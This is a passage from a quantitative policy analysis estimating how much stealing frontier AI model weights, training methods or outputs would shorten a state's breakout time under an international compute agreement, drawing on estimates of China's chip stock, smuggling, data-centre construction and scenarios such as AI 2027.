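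Analysts have to convert these lags into factors of effective compute before using them in a breakout calculation. Physical compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year if efficiency triples and about 30-fold if efficiency grows sixfold. The factor for a lag of m months is the yearly growth factor raised to the power m/12.

| Lag | Factor at 15-fold growth | Factor at 30-fold growth |
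|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 8 months | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 14 months | 24 | 53 |

A follower seven months behind therefore trails the leaders in effective compute by a factor of about five to seven, and a theft would save it 80 to 86 percent of the effective compute in the leading model. If the lag were four months, the theft would save 60 to 68 percent.

These lags probably understate the thief's head start. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the gap may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because the leading companies don't always release their best models. If a thief took an unreleased model that was three months ahead of anything public, a seven-month lag would become ten months and the factor would rise to between 10 and 17.

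### Months after the frontier stops

If an agreement halts large training runs, calendar lag keeps growing even though the leaders have stopped advancing. Suppose the halt begins when a state is seven months behind, and nobody trains anything for a year. The leaders will then have passed the state's level 19 months earlier, so Epoch AI's method would give a lag of 19 months. Yet the best model will still have five to seven times the effective compute of the state's model, and stealing it would save the state exactly as much as it would have before the halt.

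A lag measured in months also reflects the frontier's pace before the halt, when each month included new data centres, larger budgets and the work of thousands of researchers. A violator with a fixed chip stock would need a different amount of time to make the same progress. The sensible procedure is to convert the lag once into a factor of effective compute, using the growth rate from before the halt, and then use only that factor.

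An agreement that capped only training compute would slow the leaders without stopping them, as Finke points out, because their algorithms and data would still improve. A month of lag would then correspond to a much smaller factor of effective compute than before.

### Weights, recipe or outputs

A state can copy a leading developer's model weights, learn the training recipe, or collect the model's outputs and train on them. Weights increase the effective compute the state already has, while the recipe increases A, the efficiency of all its later training.

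*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, excluding weights and raw data. The paper argues that stolen weights give a thief a capability it can use immediately, whereas insights let it build frontier models, generation after generation. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A rival that learned the method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

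Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that such a theft could compress years of progress, but they decline to estimate the effect of stealing any particular insight. They cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a state whose methods were one year behind would need a third as much compute for all later training if it obtained the current methods, and a state two years behind would need a ninth. The real saving could be much larger or smaller, because developers working at the same time differ so much in efficiency.

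Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a thief needs enough compute, data and engineering talent to use a stolen recipe, though one that lacks them could sell the recipe to someone better equipped. Stolen weights are useful to a much wider range of thieves, because anyone with enough chips to run the model can use it.

Anyone who holds the weights can also see the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind the model. Banerjee doubts that they reveal much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. But he thinks a thief who obtained the weights would probably have obtained many of the developer's secrets as well. An estimate that counts only the weights may therefore be too low.

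Training on a leader's outputs saves a follower less per model than stealing the weights would, but followers already do it on a large scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it, and names Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a source of training data for Kimi K3. If the agencies are right, some of the best open-weight models get part of their capability from outputs taken from the leaders, so the baseline already includes some of what a theft of weights would otherwise have provided.

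The agencies write that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't say by how much. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues object that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

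The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, months after the first versions of both. The agencies may have meant later versions, but the list is poor evidence of how much distillation contributed to the first ones.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the best attempt at an estimate, concluding that distillation probably makes a follower several times as efficient but doesn't close a tenfold gap in compute. The evidence is thin. When developers trained older Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the apparent saving ranged from several-fold on a test of graduate-level science to more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, which suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by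 distillation, beat similar models while using a sixth as many training tokens, but other improvements contributed. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

According to the same essay, followers probably don't gain much by copying published or leaked ideas, since leaders copy followers too. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to spend perhaps three months training a model, a wait it could avoid by stealing the weights.

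The example from the start of the section shows how the three kinds of taking compare. Suppose that the leader's recipe would double the state's efficiency, and that training on the leader's outputs would quadruple it, but only until the state matches the leader's model. The table gives the physical compute that the state would still need to reach the original danger threshold and a nearer one, if all the compute in a model counts towards a stronger model.

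| What the state has | Threshold at 6 × 10^27 | Threshold at 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Its old model only | 1.18 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The leader's outputs | 1.11 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The leader's weights | 1.08 × 10^28 FLOP | 8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The leader's recipe | 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Weights and recipe | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

A recipe that doubles efficiency halves the compute still needed to reach the threshold, however far away the threshold is. Stolen weights save slightly more than half of that compute if the threshold is close, but less than a tenth if it is far above any existing model. The model's outputs save about three quarters as much as the weights in both cases, so a state that can freely query the leader's model has less reason to steal it. Stolen weights are therefore the greater risk to an agreement that cautiously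 sets its threshold just above today's models, while leaked methods are the greater risk if the threshold is distant.

### The experiments behind the final run

Training compute normally means the compute used in the final run, which produces the released model. Developers spend much more on the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including a reported $3 billion for training and about $2 billion for research. For the research figure, Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread the cost over several years. The underlying figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the end of the year, so they are partly projections.

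Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6 percent of its R&D compute budget, or roughly $500 million, on final training runs. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. The cost of the largest final run, for GPT-4.5, is uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low figures together give about $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. Spending has grown since, and Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025.

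A thief that takes a finished model avoids paying for the experiments as well as the final run. The saving is less than ten times the cost of the final run, though, because some of OpenAI's experiments were for later models or led nowhere. A follower could also skip some experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leader.

Denain and Wu looked for evidence of such skipping in two Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax seems to experiment less than OpenAI relative to its final runs, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Without them its share would be about 12 percent, which is a lower bound because the calculation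 leaves the experiments for those models in the total. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

These shares still give a rough idea of what a follower would pay to build an equal model. At MiniMax's share, total spending is 4.4 times the cost of the final runs, and at Z.ai's it is about eight times. The ratio in FLOP is lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, the total would be 2.7 times the final runs for MiniMax and 4.6 times for Z.ai. In the example, these ratios would raise the gross compute needed to replace the model from 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to between 3 and 5.5 × 10^27.

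Distance covered counts only the training of the model itself and leaves all this out. It understates both what the thief has avoided so far and what the thief has left to do. A state that wants to train a stronger model than the one it stole will have to run its own experiments, and it can learn little from the weights about which ideas the developer tried and abandoned. The recipe would help it more, because it sums up what the developer learned from its experiments.

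### How the gain shrinks

The weights themselves don't deteriorate, but the compute they save falls over time. With t for the time since the theft, the saving in physical compute is:

saving(t) = (E_stolen − E_baseline(t)) / A(t)

The saving shrinks as better methods raise A, the thief's efficiency, and as new open-weight models raise the baseline. If the baseline stays fixed, the saving halves every seven or eight months when A triples each year, and in under four months when A grows tenfold a year. The saving falls to zero as soon as someone releases an open-weight model as good as the stolen one, as it did for GPT-5.

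A stolen recipe also loses value over time, though less predictably. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that this can happen when a better technique replaces the stolen one or when others discover the same technique independently. They expect some insights to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

An agreement that capped training compute would stop developers from releasing much larger open-weight models, so the baseline would rise only as fast as methods improved. If the agreement also banned research into better training methods, as MIRI's draft does, A would grow more slowly too. If the ban held progress to 1.2-fold a year, the saving from a theft would take almost four years to halve, instead of seven or eight months. The best weights that existed when the agreement began could stay worth stealing for a decade, so their owners would have to guard them for that long.

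How much a ban slows the decline depends on the thief. A government willing to steal weights may also be willing to do secret research. It would have to work without other people's publications, but its A could keep rising while everyone else's stood still. The stolen weights would then matter less to it, because it could train an equal model more cheaply, but the rise in A would also bring the threshold closer.

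The same trade-off applies to the ban as a whole. In the example, the stolen weights save the state 10^27 FLOP, and it still needs 1.08 × 10^28 to reach the original threshold. Without the ban, if its methods improved threefold a year for two years, the weights would save it only 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but it would need just 1.2 × 10^27 more. A research ban therefore increases the compute that stolen weights save, but the thief still needs more compute to reach the threshold than it would without the ban.

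## From a head start to months for a given chip stock

A head start is an amount of work, so converting it into months requires knowing how fast the thief works. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in the inputs, several of which nobody knows to within a factor of two.

### Dividing the remaining work by the speed

The effective compute that a state produces in one day is:

R = A × N × f × u × p × 86,400

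N is the chip stock in H100e, f is an H100's full speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. p is the share of the stock the state puts on the training run, since it will need some of its chips for other work. Multiplying these four by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives physical FLOP per day, and the state's algorithmic efficiency, A, converts that into effective compute.

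If the danger threshold is E_D, a state that starts from nothing needs E_D / R days to reach it. A state that has stolen a model with an effective compute of E_S needs:

T = (E_D − E_S) / R

The subtraction is valid only if all the compute in the stolen model counts towards a stronger one, which is a generous assumption.

The theft saves E_S / R days. Dividing that by the original breakout time gives the share of time saved, and R cancels:

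share saved = E_S / E_D

If the stolen model has a tenth of the threshold's effective compute, the theft shortens any state's breakout time by a tenth, whether the state has a hundred thousand chips or five million. The chip stock determines only how many months that tenth amounts to. The time saved is the time the state would have needed to train an equal model itself, so it does not depend on the threshold.

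### A worked example

Suppose the stolen model has 5 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, measured relative to its developer's methods, and the danger threshold is 5 × 10^27. The state has 500,000 H100e and uses them all for the training run. Each performs 10^15 operations per second at full speed, and utilisation is 40 percent. The state's methods are a third as efficient as the developer's, so A is 1/3.

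The chips perform 5 × 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP a day. A third of that, 5.76 × 10^24, is the daily effective compute. Starting from nothing, the state would need 5 × 10^27 / (5.76 × 10^24) ≈ 868 days. The first column below gives the results for this threshold. The other two use a threshold at twice the stolen model's level and one that the stolen model has already reached.

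| What the state steals | Threshold at 5 × 10^27 | Threshold at 10^27 | Threshold at 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 868 days | 174 days | 87 days |
| Weights | 781 days | 87 days | Set-up time only |
| Recipe | 289 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| Weights and recipe | 260 days | 29 days | Set-up time only |

The weights alone save 87 days in every column. This is a tenth of the breakout time when the threshold is far away, half when the threshold is at twice the stolen model's level, and all of it when the model is already dangerous. The recipe cuts the breakout time by two thirds in every column, so the weights save only 29 days for a state that already has the recipe.

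In the right-hand column, the formula gives zero for a state that has stolen the weights, since no training remains. The state still needs time to load the model onto chips it already has and get it working, probably days or weeks if its companies already run large models. Inspectors counting training operations would not lengthen that time.

The example assumes the state has no useful model of its own. If it could download and build on a model with an effective compute of 10^26, its breakout time without a theft would fall by 17 days, and the theft would save 69 days instead of 87.

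No developer would spend 868 days training one model, because better chips and methods would arrive long before training finished. The longer results are best read as the amount of work left at today's speed, while the shorter ones are closer to actual schedules.

### Smuggled chips

The hardest chips to count in a state's stock are those it never declared. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public attempt to count them for China, estimates that 660,000 H100e entered the country in violation of American export controls through the end of 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute at the time, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

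Epoch AI made two separate estimates of the same quantity. For one, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected cases. Its median guess, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of the traffic is detected, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The resulting median was 530,000 H100e.

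The other estimate starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The inputs are very uncertain. For 2025, there could be anywhere from 20 to 200 dealers, and a single dealer could sell from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e.

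Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to get a distribution. Epoch AI then took a weighted average of the draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the first because it is based on more documented cases. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified to the extent that the two estimates' errors are independent. But both estimates use some of the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

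ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e. The two estimates are closer in chip count (378,000 and 466,000) than in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

### China's total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, adds up every source of supply it could find.

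| Source of chips | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

If Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips replaces ChinaTalk's, the stock inside China comes to about 2 million H100e, a third of it smuggled, as Epoch AI calculated. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. ChinaTalk found the match encouraging but claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The ranges are so wide that the two medians could easily agree by luck.

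The newest total is much higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e of compute in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Like ChinaTalk's total, this one includes domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Some of the increase since April must reflect real growth, because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the two totals come from different models, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth.

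Even 4.6 million is a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. The Institute for Progress says the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, but that Chinese models are only six and a half months behind, with distillation a major reason. Distillation stops helping once a follower passes the best existing model, so a small chip stock should slow a breakout more than it has slowed Chinese developers so far.

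### Chips that a government can count on

About a million of the 4.6 million H100e are in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies rent them. A government planning to break an agreement could not rely on these, because the host country or the cloud company could cut off access on the day the violation became known. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that in November 2026 the United States issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute, but it calls enforcement by the Commerce Department doubtful.

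Without the rented chips, China would have about 3.6 million H100e, and its capacity to train the most advanced models would fall by a larger share than its total supply. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips are a fifth of that supply but a third of that capacity, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. In April the newsletter had argued the opposite, that delays in communicating with distant data centres would rule out large training runs on rented chips. A reader questioned that at the time, saying that legal limits on sending user data abroad were a likelier obstacle.

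How quickly the stock grows depends heavily on American policy. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, could shrink that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Since January 2026, the US government has considered applications to export the H200, subject to conditions.

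China would struggle to replace lost imports with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. So if other countries stopped selling chips to a violator, treating N as constant would be a reasonable approximation for a breakout of about a year.

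If imports continued, the constant-stock formula would overestimate breakout time. Suppose the stock in the worked example grew 1.9-fold a year, the rate that the Institute for Progress projects for China. With R growing exponentially at that rate, breakout would take 527 days instead of 868 without a theft, and 492 days instead of 781 with stolen weights. The theft would then save only 35 days, or 7 percent of the total. This share is smaller than E_S / E_D because the days saved are the last ones, when the thief would have had the most chips.

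The next table applies the example's other assumptions to published estimates of the chip stock, with each stock held constant and the threshold at 5 × 10^27. The first three stocks are Epoch AI's lower bound, median and upper bound for smuggled chips. The last two are the Institute for Progress totals without and with rented chips.

| Chips on the run, H100e | Nothing stolen | Weights stolen | Days saved | Weights and recipe stolen |
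|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1,497 days | 1,347 days | 150 | 449 days |
| 660,000 | 658 days | 592 days | 66 | 197 days |
| 1.6 million | 271 days | 244 days | 27 | 81 days |
| 3.6 million | 121 days | 109 days | 12 | 36 days |
| 4.6 million | 94 days | 85 days | 9 | 28 days |

The theft takes five months off the breakout time of a state with only the smallest of these stocks, and less than two weeks off that of a state with all of China's compute. Governments that worry about theft by a major power may be looking at the wrong thief, at least when the threshold is distant, because the states with the fewest chips gain the most time. (They also take much longer to finish, which gives others more time to find out.)

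### From chips on paper to chips on the run

The last two rows of the table are unrealistic, because no government could put every AI chip in the country on one training run. In a demand-side estimate, ChinaTalk attributes about 32 percent of China's compute to surveillance, military-adjacent systems, recommendation algorithms and unknown uses, but calls this the hardest part to pin down. The recommendation systems behind Douyin, a video app, and Taobao, a shopping platform, run day and night with little drop in demand. A government could switch them off, but the public and foreign intelligence agencies would notice.

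On this reading, the 500,000 H100e in the worked example could be the whole stock of a smaller country or about 11 percent of China's. For comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and customers.

How long a training run takes also depends on where the chips are. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A run on 500,000 H100e would need the equivalent of six such sites working on the same model, and the chips would lose some speed waiting for data from other sites.

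The example assumes 40 percent utilisation. Rogers's *US export controls boost innovation in China* reports that Meta reached about that level with Llama 3.1-405B, using 16,384 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia software. Chinese chips probably do worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the network connecting the chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's equivalent, and that common machine learning software supports the system less well. The Institute for Progress adds that Huawei's software malfunctions more and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. If utilisation fell from 40 to 25 percent, the breakout time with stolen weights would rise from 781 to 1,250 days.

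Nvidia does not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is still unclear how easily other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk also does not deduct burned-out chips from its total, which would matter more the longer a run lasted.

The assumed speed of an H100 is another possible source of error. Epoch AI defines an H100e by the chip's rated speed with 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The example uses the speed with 16-bit numbers, which is about half that, or 10^15. Training in 8-bit precision throughout would roughly halve every breakout time in this section, if the extra rounding errors did not harm the model, so an estimate that doesn't state the precision is hard to check.

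An H100e is also a measure of training speed, so it can badly understate how useful a chip is for running a model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with export controls. It has little processing power but can move data in and out of memory quickly. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably more powerful than an H100 for running models. If the stolen model is already at the danger threshold, China is therefore better equipped than its H100e total implies.

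### When the chips have nowhere to go

All the figures so far are for chips that are already installed. If the state still has to build a site, the formula gains a term:

T = T_build + (E_D − E_S) / R

Stolen weights don't shorten T_build, so they save a smaller share of the total time. At the Horinger site, for example, which Epoch AI tracked through satellite images and company disclosures, workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building, with 19,000 H100e, started operating in June 2025. The site reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, almost three years after work began, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. At the same cost and power consumption per H100e, a site with 500,000 H100e would cost about $40 billion, and its computing equipment would draw roughly a gigawatt.

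Epoch AI forecasts later buildings at Horinger using an average of about two years from the start of the shell to operation near full capacity. A similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. Installing the servers takes only about three months of this time. Epoch AI's method for American sites allows 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation, including the network. Even a state with an empty, finished building would therefore need a few months to start operating it.

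The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans a site of about a gigawatt in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The fastest American projects take less time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt, with xAI's Colossus 2 projected to take 12 months.

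If the state in the worked example needed 550 days to build its site, its breakout time would be 1,418 days without the theft and 1,331 days with it, so the theft would shorten that time by 6 percent instead of 10. If the threshold were also twice the stolen model's level, the theft would shorten it by 12 percent instead of 50.

A state can avoid this delay by building data centres before it breaks the agreement. Data centres have many lawful uses, and an agreement like MIRI's would leave many of them running. Building time is therefore an obstacle mainly for a state that has few data centres or whose partners have required it to dismantle them. Money shortens the wait only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an AI company can rent chips worth up to $30 million almost at once and needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion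 worth. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three.

Finke uses building times to decide how much notice a state should give before it leaves an agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build, so he recommends four months' notice to let the signatories stay ahead. MIRI's draft sets the notice period at twelve months.

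A theft could make the shorter period, four months, inadequate. In the worked example with the nearer threshold, a state with its chips already installed would need 174 days without stolen weights, more than four months, but only 87 days with them. Twelve months would cover both cases. If the state also had the recipe, it would need 29 days, about a quarter of the four months.

### Which inputs matter most

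The table below varies one input at a time from the case in which the state has stolen the weights and needs 781 days. It ranks the inputs by the ratio of the longest result to the shortest. The ranges are rough judgments informed by the estimates above, not confidence intervals.

| Input | Range | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^28 FLOP | Set-up time only to 8,594 days |
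| Chips on the run (N × p) | 4.6 million to 81,000 H100e | 85 to 4,823 days |
| Thief's efficiency (A) | 1 to 0.1 | 260 to 2,604 days |
| Utilisation (u) | 50 to 20 percent | 625 to 1,563 days |
| Speed per chip (f) | 2 × 10^15 to 10^15 FLOP per second | 391 to 781 days |
| Building time | None to two years | 781 to 1,511 days |
| Theft of the weights | Stolen or not | 781 or 868 days |

The threshold matters most by a wide margin. Lowering it tenfold leaves the thief with nothing to train, and raising it tenfold leaves more than 23 years of work. A tenfold error is quite possible, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

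A given percentage change in the threshold also affects the remaining time more than the same percentage change in the other inputs. Doubling the chips, the efficiency or the utilisation halves the remaining time, wherever the threshold is. Raising the threshold by 1 percent lengthens the remaining time by E_D / (E_D − E_S) percent. This is 1.1 percent when the threshold is ten times the stolen model's effective compute, 2 percent when it is twice as high, and 11 percent when it is only a tenth higher. An error in the threshold therefore distorts the estimate most when the stolen model is already close to the threshold, which is also when a theft is most dangerous.

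For chips, most of the range comes from p, the share that the state could bring together, and less from N. Epoch AI's bounds for smuggled chips differ by a factor of five or six, while one Huawei site and the national total differ by a factor of 57. Intelligence about where the chips are and how they are being used may therefore improve an estimate more than a better count of smuggled chips.

The range for efficiency assumes a country with a serious AI industry. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found efficiency differences of up to 61-fold between developers, and with a range that wide, efficiency would matter as much as chips. Efficiency is also harder to observe than chips, because a government can improve its methods without buying or building anything that inspectors would see.

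The theft comes last in the table because the example sets the threshold at ten times the stolen model's level. If the threshold were twice the stolen model's level, the theft would halve the breakout time, as would doubling the chip stock. If the threshold were equal to the stolen model's level, the theft would matter more than everything else in the table.

The inputs are multiplied together, so their uncertainties compound. A thief who used 4.6 million H100e for the run, with the developer's efficiency and 50 percent utilisation, would reach a threshold at twice the stolen model's level in two and a half days. With 81,000 H100e, a tenth of the developer's efficiency, 20 percent utilisation and a threshold at 5 × 10^28, the thief would need about 970 years. Neither combination is likely, but both use only values from the ranges above, so a breakout time is of almost no use to a negotiator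 unless its assumptions are stated.

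## Published estimates of breakout time and of what a theft adds

The few published estimates of how long an AI breakout would take come from scenarios and policy proposals, so most of their inputs are judgments. The estimates also differ in what the violator starts with. In some it has a stolen model, and in others it has only undeclared chips or whatever model an agreement permits. Comparing them requires separating the months that depend on the chips from the months that depend on the weights.

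### A rival with a fifth of the compute

In 2024, participants in an online debate about protecting models from theft discussed an example with two rivals, which could be companies or countries. The leader has an AI that automates 90 percent of AI research and development, and enough chips to train a much better successor in four months. The successor could train a nearly superintelligent model in another four months. The follower has the weights of the first model but only a fifth of the leader's compute. If progress is proportional to compute, the follower needs 20 months for each step, or 40 months in total.

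Without the weights, the follower would have needed about 18 months to build an equally good model, with an 80 percent interval of 12 to 24 months. The theft cuts its total time from 58 months to 40, or by just under a third. The 18 months is an assumption, but it fits the rest of the example, because 18 months of work with a fifth of the leader's compute equals 3.6 months of the leader's work, a little less than one step.

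On these central figures, the leader finishes 32 months ahead after a theft and 50 months ahead without one, so the theft does not decide who wins. The danger comes from both sides' uncertainty. The leader needs about eight months and thinks the follower could take anywhere from 5 to 80, so it can't rule out losing. It therefore hurries and uses less of its compute for safety. If the follower had no weights, the leader could count on at least 12 + 5 = 17 months, which would leave time for safety work and negotiations.

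That arithmetic counts only one of the two steps the follower has to take, and five months is the shortest plausible time for one step. Counting both raises the leader's worst case to at least 10 months with the theft and 22 without it. Ten months is longer than the eight the leader expects to need, but shorter than the 16 it might need if its own work went badly. The leader therefore still has a reason to hurry, but a weaker one than the example suggests.

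One participant replied that a small actor gains little by stealing a model, because using it for anything dangerous would take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute, which is hard to spend in secret. The same participant was unsure how much compute dangerous uses would need. Another objected that a weak state seeking help with a biological weapon might need only a little inference, after which it would no longer need the model. They had different danger thresholds in mind. The first was thinking of a superintelligence that the thief still has to train, and the second of a stolen model that is already dangerous for the thief's purpose.

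The sceptic also doubted that better protection would slow a race. A government that can't examine its rival's model has to guess how good it is. If it sees a 30 percent chance of being far behind, it will probably invest more, and the rival will notice and do the same. Governments that know how many warheads the other side has can avoid some of this escalation. Others in the debate pointed out that a government doesn't acquire its rival's warheads by counting them, but if it steals a model to examine it, it can also use it.

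The example gives the two sides' compute only as a ratio. To apply it to a real country, an analyst would have to add estimates of the chip stock and the danger threshold, and allow for growth in both sides' compute.

### A theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) includes a theft of weights in its month-by-month story about the development of superhuman AI. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field. China is about six months behind and has 12 percent of the world's AI compute. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. By then it has moved 40 percent of its compute to a single development zone for one national AI project.

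*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement that gives the numbers behind the story, projects a world stock of 40 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. Of the 40 million, China has 4.8 million and the zone has 1.9 million, while OpenBrain averages 7 million in early 2027. The projection for China has held up well so far. The Institute for Progress, which also counts rented chips, estimates 4.6 million for 2026.

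The same supplement gives the figures needed to estimate what the theft saves. Training Agent-2 takes 2 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenBrain does this in about a year on 1.9 million H100e, which is 36 percent of its 14 percent share of a world stock of 38 million. The Chinese zone has the same number of chips, so with equally good methods it would also need about a year to train such a model, if it did nothing else. Using all of China's chips would shorten this to about five months, close to the six-month lag in the story.

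Kokotajlo and colleagues don't calculate this saving. In their story, the main benefit of the theft is faster research. OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 percent faster with an earlier model, Agent-1, and three times as fast with Agent-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. Tripling only the algorithmic half would double the overall rate of progress, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2.

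China would probably gain less than that, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Dean expects OpenBrain to use only about 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers in 2027, because running more would leave too little for experiments, which take 14 percent early in the year and 35 percent by the end. The Chinese zone has little more than a quarter of OpenBrain's chips, so it could not test as many ideas even with the same model.

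The advantage also fades quickly. A month after the theft, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which speeds up its algorithmic progress fourfold. China's leaders had considered stealing Agent-1 in 2026 but worried that they might succeed only once. By Dean's figures, waiting for Agent-2 gave them a model with five times the training compute of Agent-1. One critic thought it naive to assume a state could steal weights only once or twice. Another reader replied that the story has only three main models before December 2027, so two thefts would already cover most of them.

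In the story, Russian spies regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia doesn't have enough compute and has no notable AI project of its own in which to use them.

Both of the story's endings follow the theft, so there is no version without the theft to compare. The story's dates also no longer match its authors' forecasts. In July 2025 they pushed their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers back by a year and a half.

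### A covert project under an agreement

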